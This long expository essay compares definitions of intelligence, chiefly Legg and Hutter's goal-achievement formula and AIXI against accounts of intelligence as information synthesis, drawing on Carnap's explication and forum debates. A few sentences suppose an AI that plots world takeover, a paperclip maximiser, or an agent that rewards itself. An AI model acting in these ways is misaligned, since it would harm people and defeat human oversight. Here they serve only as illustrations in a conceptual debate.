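# Defining intelligence: the ability to achieve goals and the synthesis of information

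## What the disagreement is about

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), recounts in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* that the computer scientist Shane Legg once collected seventy-one definitions. Two meanings matter most in arguments about AI. Writers on its risks usually follow Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Other people use the word to mean understanding, which is the ability to gather information, combine it and draw correct conclusions from it. This second ability is roughly what "information synthesis" means. In everyday speech people call both abilities "intelligence", mostly without noticing the difference.

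Which of two people counts as more intelligent can depend on the definition used. In an invented case, an analyst correctly answers every question about a market, such as why copper fell in March or what the yen would do if the Bank of Japan raised interest rates by half a point, but never trades. A trader in the same office has grown rich over twenty years of booms and crashes but can explain very little of it. Defining intelligence as the synthesis of information favors the analyst, while defining it as the ability to achieve goals favors the trader.

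If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the trader has a much better record. But success in one market is weak evidence of an ability to achieve goals in a *wide range* of environments, and the analyst might have the ability to get rich by trading without ever having used it. If intelligence is information synthesis, the analyst wins easily, and the trader's fortune is at most a hint that the trader takes in more than they can put into words. Someone could know every answer the analyst ever gave and every trade the trader ever made and still not know whom to call more intelligent, because they would first have to decide what the word means.

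### Agents, world models and two kinds of rationality

An agent is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a dog, a trader or a chess program. Its environment is everything it interacts with, which for the trader includes prices, brokers and other traders. A goal is an outcome that the agent's choices serve, such as a larger bank balance for the trader. A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. The analyst presumably has one, since nobody can look up how a rate rise that never happened would have affected the yen.

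The two characters also differ, roughly, in which kind of rationality they display. Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* Epistemic rationality is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values, or "steering reality". Looking around a room and correctly concluding that a bookcase stands against the wall is an example of the first, and walking over to the bookcase to get a book is an example of the second.

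Suppose there is no bookcase, and the person walks over anyway because she falsely believes there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes the instrumentally rational person as one who adopts suitable means to her ends, and it separates the question of whether her attitudes and actions cohere from other things "rational" might mean. The walk was coherent with her beliefs and goals, and only the belief was at fault. Yudkowsky, who sometimes calls instrumental rationality "winning", would presumably be less forgiving of a person who did this every day. The narrower reading, on which instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals given one's beliefs, is more useful for keeping the two abilities apart. Instrumental rationality is therefore less than the ability to achieve goals, since an agent with perfectly coherent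 plans but very inaccurate beliefs will achieve very little.

Each kind has a mathematical standard. For beliefs it is probability theory, which forbids, for instance, rating "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz", because $P(A) \geq P(A \text{ and } B)$ whatever $A$ and $B$ are. For actions it is decision theory, in its usual form the rule of choosing the action $a$ with the highest expected utility

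$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values it. The probabilities come from the agent's world model and the utilities from its goals.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) describes two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence is accuracy of prediction, they are equally intelligent, and Chen counts this against such definitions. Whether the person without the umbrella is worse at achieving goals depends on what those goals are. Suppose both put the chance of rain at 70%, and carrying an umbrella causes each of them 2 units of annoyance. For someone to whom a soaking means 10 units, going without has an expected annoyance of 7, so the umbrella is the better choice.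 For someone to whom a soaking means only 2 units, going without has an expected annoyance of 1.4, so the umbrella is a mistake. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to guess at the goals, and can therefore misjudge how well an agent achieves them.

The same disagreement appears in arguments about AI. In one online exchange, a participant restated an opponent's view to check it, saying that some people take "intelligence" to mean forming correct beliefs, when it properly means choosing among many courses of action by how well each fits a criterion. The opponent broadly accepted the summary and added that this choosing need not be visible from the outside, since a machine could sit motionless while plotting to take over the world. The two then argued over whether one of them was twisting the other's words.

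A more prominent version appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models are generally intelligent. They granted that these models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted, but argued that intelligence doesn't require this. On their view, the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent, taken as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They set a similarly modest bar for having a world model, which is the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances differed. By these standards, the analyst would count as intelligent even if they never placed a trade.

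In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that the authors had hardly argued the point. Conner called it at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. The disagreement is over whether a system that fits the description of the models should be called intelligent. Conner did not dispute the description itself.

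*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, makes a claim about what causes intelligence, so it supports Conner's side less than it may seem to. It describes agency as "a core element" of how AI systems can become more intelligent, and argues that in nature the advantages of agency drove the development of intelligence. But acting in the world might be the best way to acquire knowledge even if intelligence consists entirely in the knowledge. In the same way, practice is the best way to learn the piano but isn't part of what "can play the piano" means.

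### How to judge a definition when no fact settles it

Even if no observation can show that a definition of intelligence is true, the choice of definition need not be arbitrary. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term explication for replacing a vague notion, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. In a passage that Joseph Chen quotes, Carnap wrote that "the question whether the solution is right or wrong makes no good sense". One can still ask whether a proposal is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, and Carnap gave four tests for judging this.

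The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that it can be used in its place in most cases. Chen's example of a definition that fails this requirement is the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but does not describe intelligence. The similarity need not be close. Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, against ordinary usage, because a narrower concept of fish was more useful in biology.

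The new concept should also be exact. A dictionary definition of intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well" is not, since "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence". Chen adds that, to compare people with machines, the words in the definition must mean the same for both. "Memory" doesn't meet this requirement, because one can add more of it to a computer.

The concept should also be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it appears in many general laws, as temperature does in physics. Nobody can know in advance how many laws a new concept will yield, so Chen instead checks whether researchers can test for the property at reasonable cost, and whether a subject that does better in the test also tends to do better in similar situations outside it.

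Finally, it should be simple, but Carnap ranked simplicity last, as a way of choosing between concepts that are about equally fruitful.

Chen puts six definitions of intelligence through these tests. Three of them bear on the analyst and the trader.

| Test | Maximising reward | Achieving goals across environments | Predicting accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Weak: favours short-sighted behaviour and cannot tell foresight from luck | Weak: so broad that it may let in bacteria, and says little about planning | Mixed: explains planning, but not action; lets in weather-forecasting systems |
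| Exactness | Clear notation, but "reward" differs between people and machines | Good, if testers measure how far a learned skill extends to new settings | Mixed: people tend to predict "a better harvest", machines a number |
| Fruitfulness | Works between two people or two machines, poorly across the divide | Limited: nobody can test every environment | High: predictions are easy to check |
| Simplicity | Very good | Very good | Very good |

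The complaint about luck applies to the trader. Chen notes that one can compare two stock traders by their profits at the end of a day, but a good result doesn't show that the trader foresaw it. This is why clients trust an adviser with steady returns over many short periods more than one with wild swings who happens to be ahead. Luck could explain the trader's wealth after one good year, but it is a poor explanation after twenty.

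Some of the other verdicts look less secure. Chen treats Legg and Hutter's definition as one of adaptation to an environment, and objects that tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure, adapt very well but are not intelligent. But a tardigrade pursues the same goal, survival, in both conditions. Tardigrades do badly under Legg and Hutter's definition because it covers many goals as well as many environments.

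Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. This definition deals with the example of the umbrella and the weather forecast, and it has some appeal as a description of what people admire in clever people. However, it does not settle whether the analyst or the trader is more intelligent. The analyst predicts accurately but, as far as anyone knows, lacks the ability to benefit from it, while the trader benefits and may also predict accurately. Ranking them requires deciding how much each ability counts, which is what the original disagreement was about.

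Carnap's tests also allow more than one definition to stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, stresses that all four tests are matters of degree, that no explicatum is the "correct" one, and that several can coexist for different purposes. Carnap's main example was probability, where he concluded that scholars who seemed to disagree about one concept had two in mind: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. Both were legitimate, and Carnap thought no broader concept covered both. The same may well be true of "intelligence".

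Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Someone who asks whether a chatbot is really intelligent and is given a score for predictive accuracy may well agree. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, and disappear when the wording is clearer. That seems right for someone who knows everything about the analyst and the trader and still keeps asking. It is less convincing when the person meant something fairly definite and the replacement means something else.

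### Replacing the word

In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Muehlhauser advises people to stop using the word wherever it causes trouble. The name comes from a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or closely related words. He illustrates this with the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it. Albert says yes because by "sound" he means vibrations in the air, and Barry says no because he means an experience in a hearer's mind. Once each says what he means, they have nothing left to dispute. Likewise, without the word "intelligence", one can say that the analyst gives more accurate answers about the market and the trader makes more money from it. Muehlhauser replaces "intelligence" with "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas relative to the resources used. He adds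 that once he has said this is what he means, other people's preferred definitions don't affect his claims.

Setting aside the definition of intelligence can resolve the disagreement quickly. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a forum thread about the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a commenter reports several conversations about a machine that always picks the action that leads to the most paperclips. The other person objects that such a machine would not be truly intelligent. The commenter asks who cares about definitions, and the other person concedes that the machine could be very dangerous whether or not it is intelligent.

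Replacing the word creates a problem that doesn't arise in the falling tree example, where no further argument depends on the answer. In an argument, the new phrase has to replace the old word in every premise, and a premise that was plausible under one meaning may not be under another. The participant in the online exchange who imagined the plotting brick made a similar complaint, that replacing "intelligence" with "powerful optimization process" introduces the idea of a frightening AI and leads people to overlook the many harmless goals a system might have. Muehlhauser is entitled to talk about efficient optimisation, but he still has to show that the systems people build will have that property, and evidence that they answer questions well might not show it. Replacing the word therefore leaves open whether a given argument needs accurate conclusions, effective action, or both.

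The definition of intelligence matters in debates about AI risk because a warning about machines that pursue goals effectively may not apply to a machine that only answers questions, however well it answers them. Reassuring arguments can also depend on the definition. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* starts from a link between intelligence and true beliefs, counts moral truths among them, and concludes that superintelligent agents would very likely be moral.

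## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments

### From seventy-one definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Their paper, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, lists 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. A few are of little help, such as the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. But three features kept coming up. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different objectives and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these into one definition: intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of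 environments". Joseph Chen prefers a different definition but considers this one among the closest researchers have to a consensus.

The agreement comes partly from selection. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer paper that develops the sentence into a formula, Legg and Hutter start from ten psychologists' definitions, chosen because they take a similar view. Other definitions in the collection sound more like information synthesis. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and another psychologist, R. W. Young, defined it as the faculty of perceiving order in what had seemed disordered.

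Legg and Hutter don't think such definitions conflict with theirs. An agent that could not reason, learn or understand would succeed in fewer environments, so they regard these abilities as implicit in their definition. They treat intelligence as the *effect* of whatever capacities an agent has, including some that people may lack. They answer Henmon by pointing out that a library contains a great deal of knowledge and asking whether that makes it intelligent. They count knowledge only if the agent can use it for some purpose. This argument works better against the library than against the analyst from the previous section, who combines facts into answers that nobody had before.

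In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) concede that an agent with no goals might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they set the case aside because its intelligence would have no observable consequences. This is a good reason to leave the agent out of a measurement, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a definition.

### The cycle of action, observation and reward

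To express their definition mathematically, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal. They borrowed the method of animal trainers, who reward some behaviours and not others. Building the goal in would have limited each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would not have worked with a dog or with most machines of the time. In their framework, the agent receives a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its situation is, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Every agent therefore has the same goal in a narrow sense, but in a broader sense the goal can be almost anything, because the environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

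The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, the agent replies with an action $a$, and the cycle repeats, which produces a history

$$o_1 r_1 a_1\, o_2 r_2 a_2\, o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

The agent, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on the history so far. The environment, written $\mu$, likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The set-up places no conditions on what happens inside the agent, so even a huge table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it earned enough reward.

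Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game they call Two Coins. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the guesses are its actions. The environment is everything that tosses the coins and pays out. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 0 or 1 dollar.

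With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads a quarter of the time each. A player who always guesses "one" therefore makes an average of 50 cents a round, twice as much as a player who always guesses "two". If each coin instead lands heads with probability $p$, two heads come up with probability $p^2$ and exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$, so "two" becomes the better guess once $p$ is above two thirds. At $p = 0.8$, "two" is right 64% of the time and "one" 32%. The player isn't told whether the coins are fair, but one who keeps count will eventually notice the bias and switch to "two", earning more per round than a player who still guesses "one".

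"Environment" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes the agent's own body, since the agent only sends out instructions, and the source of the reward. Legg and Hutter admit that including the reward is slightly artificial, because the universe does not give anyone rewards. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the world, but they include this system in the environment for convenience. They could not put it under the agent's control, because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

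### Measuring success in one environment

An agent's success in an environment is the reward it collects, but two agents can collect it at different times. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the first agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. The second explores for 80 cycles, earning only 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are about equal after 640 cycles, and after 1,000 the second has about 936 and the first about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much one cares about the long run.

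The usual solution in reinforcement learning is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle. With a factor of 0.95, a reward ten cycles away counts for about 60% of its face value and a reward a hundred cycles away for about 0.6%, so the agent has no reason to plan much more than twenty cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want this, because for any such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then simply the total reward it can expect:

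$$V(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \leq 1.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the probability-weighted average over all the ways the interaction could go. How much an agent gains from being patient depends on when each environment gives rewards.

Two Coins as described breaks this rule because it can keep paying a dollar a round forever. A version that obeys the rule could pay half a dollar for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. With fair coins, always guessing "one" then has a value of 0.5, and always guessing "two" has a value of 0.25. Picking one of the three guesses at random has a value of one third.

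### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter made the definition's "wide range" of environments as wide as they could, including every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. They could not include every possible rule for generating observations and rewards, because there are too many for each to have a finite description, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. The environments they included can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can calculate that the probability of heads is one half, even though no program can predict a typical series of coin tosses. They add that no known law of physics would put the real world outside this set.

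The set of environments is infinite, so they cannot all count equally. Any equal weight above zero would give an infinite total. Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, because each number is twice its position in the series. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four positions, but it gives 58 for the fifth, which a test would not mark as correct. If preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents for doing so, and it will if simple environments count for more.

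Legg and Hutter also measure simplicity, using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of random digits has high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. Legg and Hutter give an environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight.

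An environment can be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter describe one that is full of intricate relationships but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It still gets a low weight because the weights are meant to favor agents that form simple hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but they reject the use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. They find "simplicity" vague and note that people interpret it in very different ways. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Scientists find both throughout nature, they note. For example, elementary particles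 make up molecules, which make up planets.

The complaint about vagueness hardly applies to Kolmogorov complexity, which is exact once one has chosen a reference machine (the computer that runs the programs), though the choice can change the results. The other complaint is harder to answer. A partial reply is that any scheme must give very complex environments tiny weights. Only finitely many environments have descriptions below a given length, and infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. But this does not show that the weight should halve with each bit, or that an environment of 20 bits should get more weight than one of 30. To justify that, one must either believe that the world is probably simple or decide to reward agents that assume it is.

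### The formula and a worked example

The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is its value in every computable environment, multiplied by the weight of that environment and added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu).$$

For example, suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist is perfect in the 3-bit environment and nearly useless in the others. A generalist does moderately well in the 1-bit and 2-bit environments and badly in the 3-bit one.

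| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The specialist scores $0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.20$ and the generalist $0.30 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.45$. The specialist's perfect performance in C adds less than half as much as the generalist's mediocre performance in A.

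However, a broader agent does not always score higher. If the specialist were perfect in A and earned 0.1 in B and C, it would score about 0.54 and beat the generalist. It loses in the table because its speciality is complex as well as narrow. How often a narrow agent could win this way in the full, infinite sum depends on which environments are simple on the chosen reference machine.

Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They compare it with a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time, the learner picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments,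 while the basic learner picks up crude regularities in a great many of them. Legg and Hutter therefore conclude that the basic learner has more universal intelligence, though they argue for this ranking without calculating the actual scores, which nobody can do.

They then improve the basic learner step by step. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't exploit this because it doesn't remember its last action, but a version with a longer memory can. In another, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down afterwards earns sixteen times as much as resting would have earned in that cycle. Rewards halve with every cycle, but climbing and sliding still earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only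 its next reward will stay at the bottom except when it climbs by accident, while one that looks two rewards ahead will climb. Each improvement raises the score. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score by definition.

It is unclear how people would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. That would be an awkward result for a definition meant to capture what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

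Never having traded does not lower the analyst's score under the formula, because the score depends on what an agent would earn in an environment that rewards trading. But an analyst who was indifferent to the reward would score as low as one who was unable to earn it.

The definition also covers information synthesis. Predicting the next item in a series is a task, so an agent that predicts well will earn reward in every environment that rewards accurate predictions. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) object only to treating prediction as sufficient for intelligence. They discuss the C-Test, an intelligence test that includes letter series such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m". The test taker's actions don't affect what comes next, and Legg and Hutter think success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator". The analyst is a very insightful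 spectator, and the definition counts that ability towards intelligence, but only as much as predictive tasks add to the total score.

### Why the measure is an average

Intelligent choices sometimes turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, the questioner hands over the note. If the player says no, the questioner keeps it. He then moves on to the next note. After a few rounds, any intelligent player will work out that "yes" is the right answer. But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot the player if the player says yes in the thirteenth round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the connection between the answers and the money might say no in that round and survive.

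Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. A measure based on this game alone would rate the dim player higher, so they measure an agent's results across all environments, where good reasoning should lead to better results on average. The comparison depends heavily on how much weight each environment gets, as some invented numbers show. If each note is worth 0.05, all twenty are worth 1. In the harmless version of the game, a player who always says yes earns 1, and a player who refuses only the thirteenth note earns 0.95. In the deadly version, the player who always says yes dies with twelve notes, worth 0.6, and the player who refuses the thirteenth still earns 0.95.

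The deadly version needs a longer description because it contains an exception. If the exception takes ten extra bits, the harmless version has 1,024 times the weight. Refusing the thirteenth note then loses 0.05 in the harmless game and gains 0.35 in the deadly one, which counts about a thousandth as much. In another version, whose description is about as long as the deadly one's, the questioner shoots players who say *no* in the thirteenth round. Refusing the note loses 0.4 there, which more than cancels the gain.

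This measure deals with much of the earlier worry about the trader's luck. $V$ is an expected value, so lucky tosses in Two Coins don't raise an agent's score. $\Upsilon$ covers all environments, so an agent gains little from being in one where its mistakes happen to help. The drawback is that the score describes how the agent would do across a vast range of imaginary worlds, rather than how it has done or will do in this one.

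### The approximation of 2011

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, replaced the infinite sum with a random sample. They generated programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, used each program as an environment, and scored an agent by its average reward. When a program is generated bit by bit at random, each extra bit halves its probability, so simple environments came up more often without the weights having to be calculated.

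The test needed several compromises. Some programs never finish, so Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle and kept about 90%. They added an instruction that produces a random symbol, so that some environments would be unpredictable. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, all simple by the standards of 2026. One acted at random, and one tracked the average reward of each action but ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, was a rough, computable approximation of AIXI that learned a model of its environment and planned by simulating possible futures. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected.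 MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by the three Q-learners, the agent that ignored its observations, and the random agent.

In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its world model seems to have been the most powerful but slow to learn, and early attempts to make it score as well in short runs failed. More planning consistently raised its score. Letting it learn a larger world model helped only up to a point, at least in runs of 50,000 cycles.

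The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied details of the set-up, such as the number of symbols or the order in which the program wrote the observation and the reward. They acknowledged that BF was the only reference machine they had tried, and that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct". The experiment does show that one can approximate the formula and get sensible results. But they counted results as sensible if the agents they already thought more intelligent scored higher, and all of those agents were learning programs of broadly the kind the formula describes.

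Legg and Veness mention a related experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small artificial environments. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. That may be right, but they also found many of their own environments incomprehensible once the programs reached about 30 symbols, so a person might well have done badly in those too.

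The formula is still used, though more as a guide than as a test. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses it as a formal basis for a scale that runs from human-level AI to superintelligence and on to AIXI. The report describes this use as "not literal". For human-level AI, it instead uses a rough comparison with the median person on most cognitive tasks.

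They also discuss the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not matter much for systems that have to work in this one. One could restrict the measure to tasks that interest people now or in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Language models are a further complication because they do most of their learning before anyone uses them, while the formula describes agents that learn as they go. Genewein and colleagues say that a fair test would either compare AIXI with the method that trained the model or give AIXI the same training data first.

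### Whether more intelligence is always better

Richard Ngo, who writes on AI risk, reworded Legg and Hutter's definition as the ability to do well at a broad range of cognitive tasks. He meant only to make it clearer to readers who don't know reinforcement learning. He wrote "tasks" because each environment comes with its own goal, and "cognitive" because readers might otherwise think a physically stronger agent is more intelligent. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent's body, including its strength, is part of the environment.

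A commenter thought the change was larger than that, and gave the example of a child who solves the pattern puzzles in an intelligence test without being particularly interested in them. People would ordinarily call this child intelligent, but it is hard to say what goal of their own the child achieves by solving the puzzles. Ngo explained that the goal comes from the environment. This partly resolved the difficulty, because the child is then doing well at a task whatever the child wants. The commenter, who had not known how the formula handled goals, became less sure that they disagreed.

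The commenter's other objection was that Legg and Hutter's definition makes more intelligence better for the agent in principle. Suppose that in every environment, an agent that thinks a little chooses an option worth 10, one that thinks a moderate amount chooses an option worth −10, and one that thinks a great deal chooses an option worth 20. The second agent is then by definition the least intelligent, even if it thinks in a more sophisticated way than the first. The commenter thought it natural to suppose that being smart usually leads to good outcomes, but wanted this to be a hypothesis that evidence could count against.

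Ngo agreed that greater intelligence can harm an agent in a particular environment, such as one where a powerful being punishes smart agents, but he did not think it could harm the agent across all environments. If extra memory or computing power had that effect, then either someone had chosen a very odd set of environments or the change had made the agent think badly. In the second case, he was content to say that a usually valuable trait had made the agent less intelligent.

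The commenter then offered a more realistic case. An agent that can prove it is dull may win the trust of others who would be wary of a clever one, and so may do better. It seems strange to call the dull agent the smarter of the two at some deeper level. Ngo liked this example. He agreed that a definition based on what goes on inside an agent, such as planning and abstraction, would be useful, and thought it would give more insight even if it ranked every agent in the same order. The commenter cared mainly about cases where the order would differ.

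The formula $\Upsilon$ doesn't really cover the case of the trusted dullard, because its environments respond only to what an agent does. A clever agent that acted dull throughout would receive exactly as much reward as a dull one. In real dealings, others may be able to look inside an agent, for example by reading a program's code, so a dull agent could have an advantage that a clever one couldn't get by acting dull.

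The more general objection seems right about how people use the word, but less serious in practice. People do say that someone was too clever for their own good, and the definition allows this to be true in one situation but not across all situations together. Yet most of what the commenter wanted to leave open remains open when put in different words. We still have to find out whether more memory, more computation or a richer world model makes an agent better at achieving goals. In the 2011 experiment, for example, MC-AIXI had the most powerful world model of the six agents but did not come first in the shorter runs.

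### Where the goals come from

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent does not choose its own goals. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that this leaves out the most important part of intelligence. In their view, defining a goal means defining a problem, and general intelligence begins with forming or identifying problems, before solving them. They hold that no all-purpose goal could fill this gap, because any course of action that served one part of the goal would work against another. They also object that the framework takes the boundary between agent and environment for granted, although in nature these boundaries form gradually.

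Their main example is evolution. Living things are very good solutions to problems that nobody stated in advance. An observer can recognise these problems only by watching how the organism lives. Weinbaum and Veitas call the process that produced these solutions intelligent, and say it deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. They say their account complements the usual definition, which they think describes well what it is to *be* intelligent but not what it is to *become* intelligent.

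The AI researcher Goertzel (2015) takes up the idea in *Superintelligence*, a long review article. He describes an open-ended intelligence as one that pursues goals but also revises them, invents new ones, and may suddenly give up a long-held one. He compares this to the way growing children get better at achieving their goals but also become interested in fundamentally different things. Goertzel sees no room for this in an agent that maximises the same quantity for ever. However, when building AI systems, he still finds it useful to work with his 1993 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

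Will Conner's complaint about the article in *Nature* was a more modest version of the same thought. Conner said that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals, and the framework can easily accommodate part of this. An agent that earns reward for scientific discoveries will have to choose which questions to work on, drop those that lead nowhere and notice problems that nobody pointed out. In doing so it forms its own goals in service of a larger one, and it will earn less reward if it forms them badly. Weinbaum and Veitas go too far when they also say that the framework excludes environments with other intelligent agents whose goals take shape during the interaction. As Genewein and colleagues point out, the computable environments include changing ones and every computable cooperative task. The only requirement is that the other agents be computable too, which excludes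 AIXI but presumably not people.

The formula leaves out changes in what an agent ultimately wants. It is harder to say whether such changes are part of intelligence, partly because it is unclear what would count as making them well. Legg and Hutter can compare how well agents achieve their goals, but Weinbaum and Veitas offer no similar way to compare how well agents or processes acquire goals. They also find at least a limited form of intelligence in stars, rivers and weather systems. This is far from the word's usual meaning, so it would not do well on Carnap's test of similarity.

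Even so, people sometimes admire a change of goals as intelligent. If a lawyer gives up the law to keep bees, her friends may call it the smartest thing she ever did. They probably mean that she had come to understand something new about the law or about herself.

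## Telling intelligence apart from resources, power and preparation

### The gift of a billion dollars

Suppose a stranger gives a billion dollars to the lawyer who took up beekeeping. She can now buy a valley full of wildflowers, build a hospital or campaign for a new law. Her ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments has grown enormously, but hardly anyone would say that she has become more intelligent. The example of the billion dollars comes from a forum post, *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, which also lists physical strength, good looks, charisma and powerful friends as things that help people achieve their goals without being part of their intelligence. The beekeeper could become more intelligent by spending some of the money on courses, but money mostly helps people in ways that don't make them more intelligent.

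A commenter replied that the gift makes no difference to Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula evaluates the same agent in every computable environment, and the agent brings only its way of choosing actions. Having a billion dollars is a fact about one environment. The author accepted this for the formula but not for the one-sentence definition, which Legg and Hutter also give on its own. That definition refers only to a "wide range" of environments, and a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone in any job or country between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when each US president was born and died would help much less often, though people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence.

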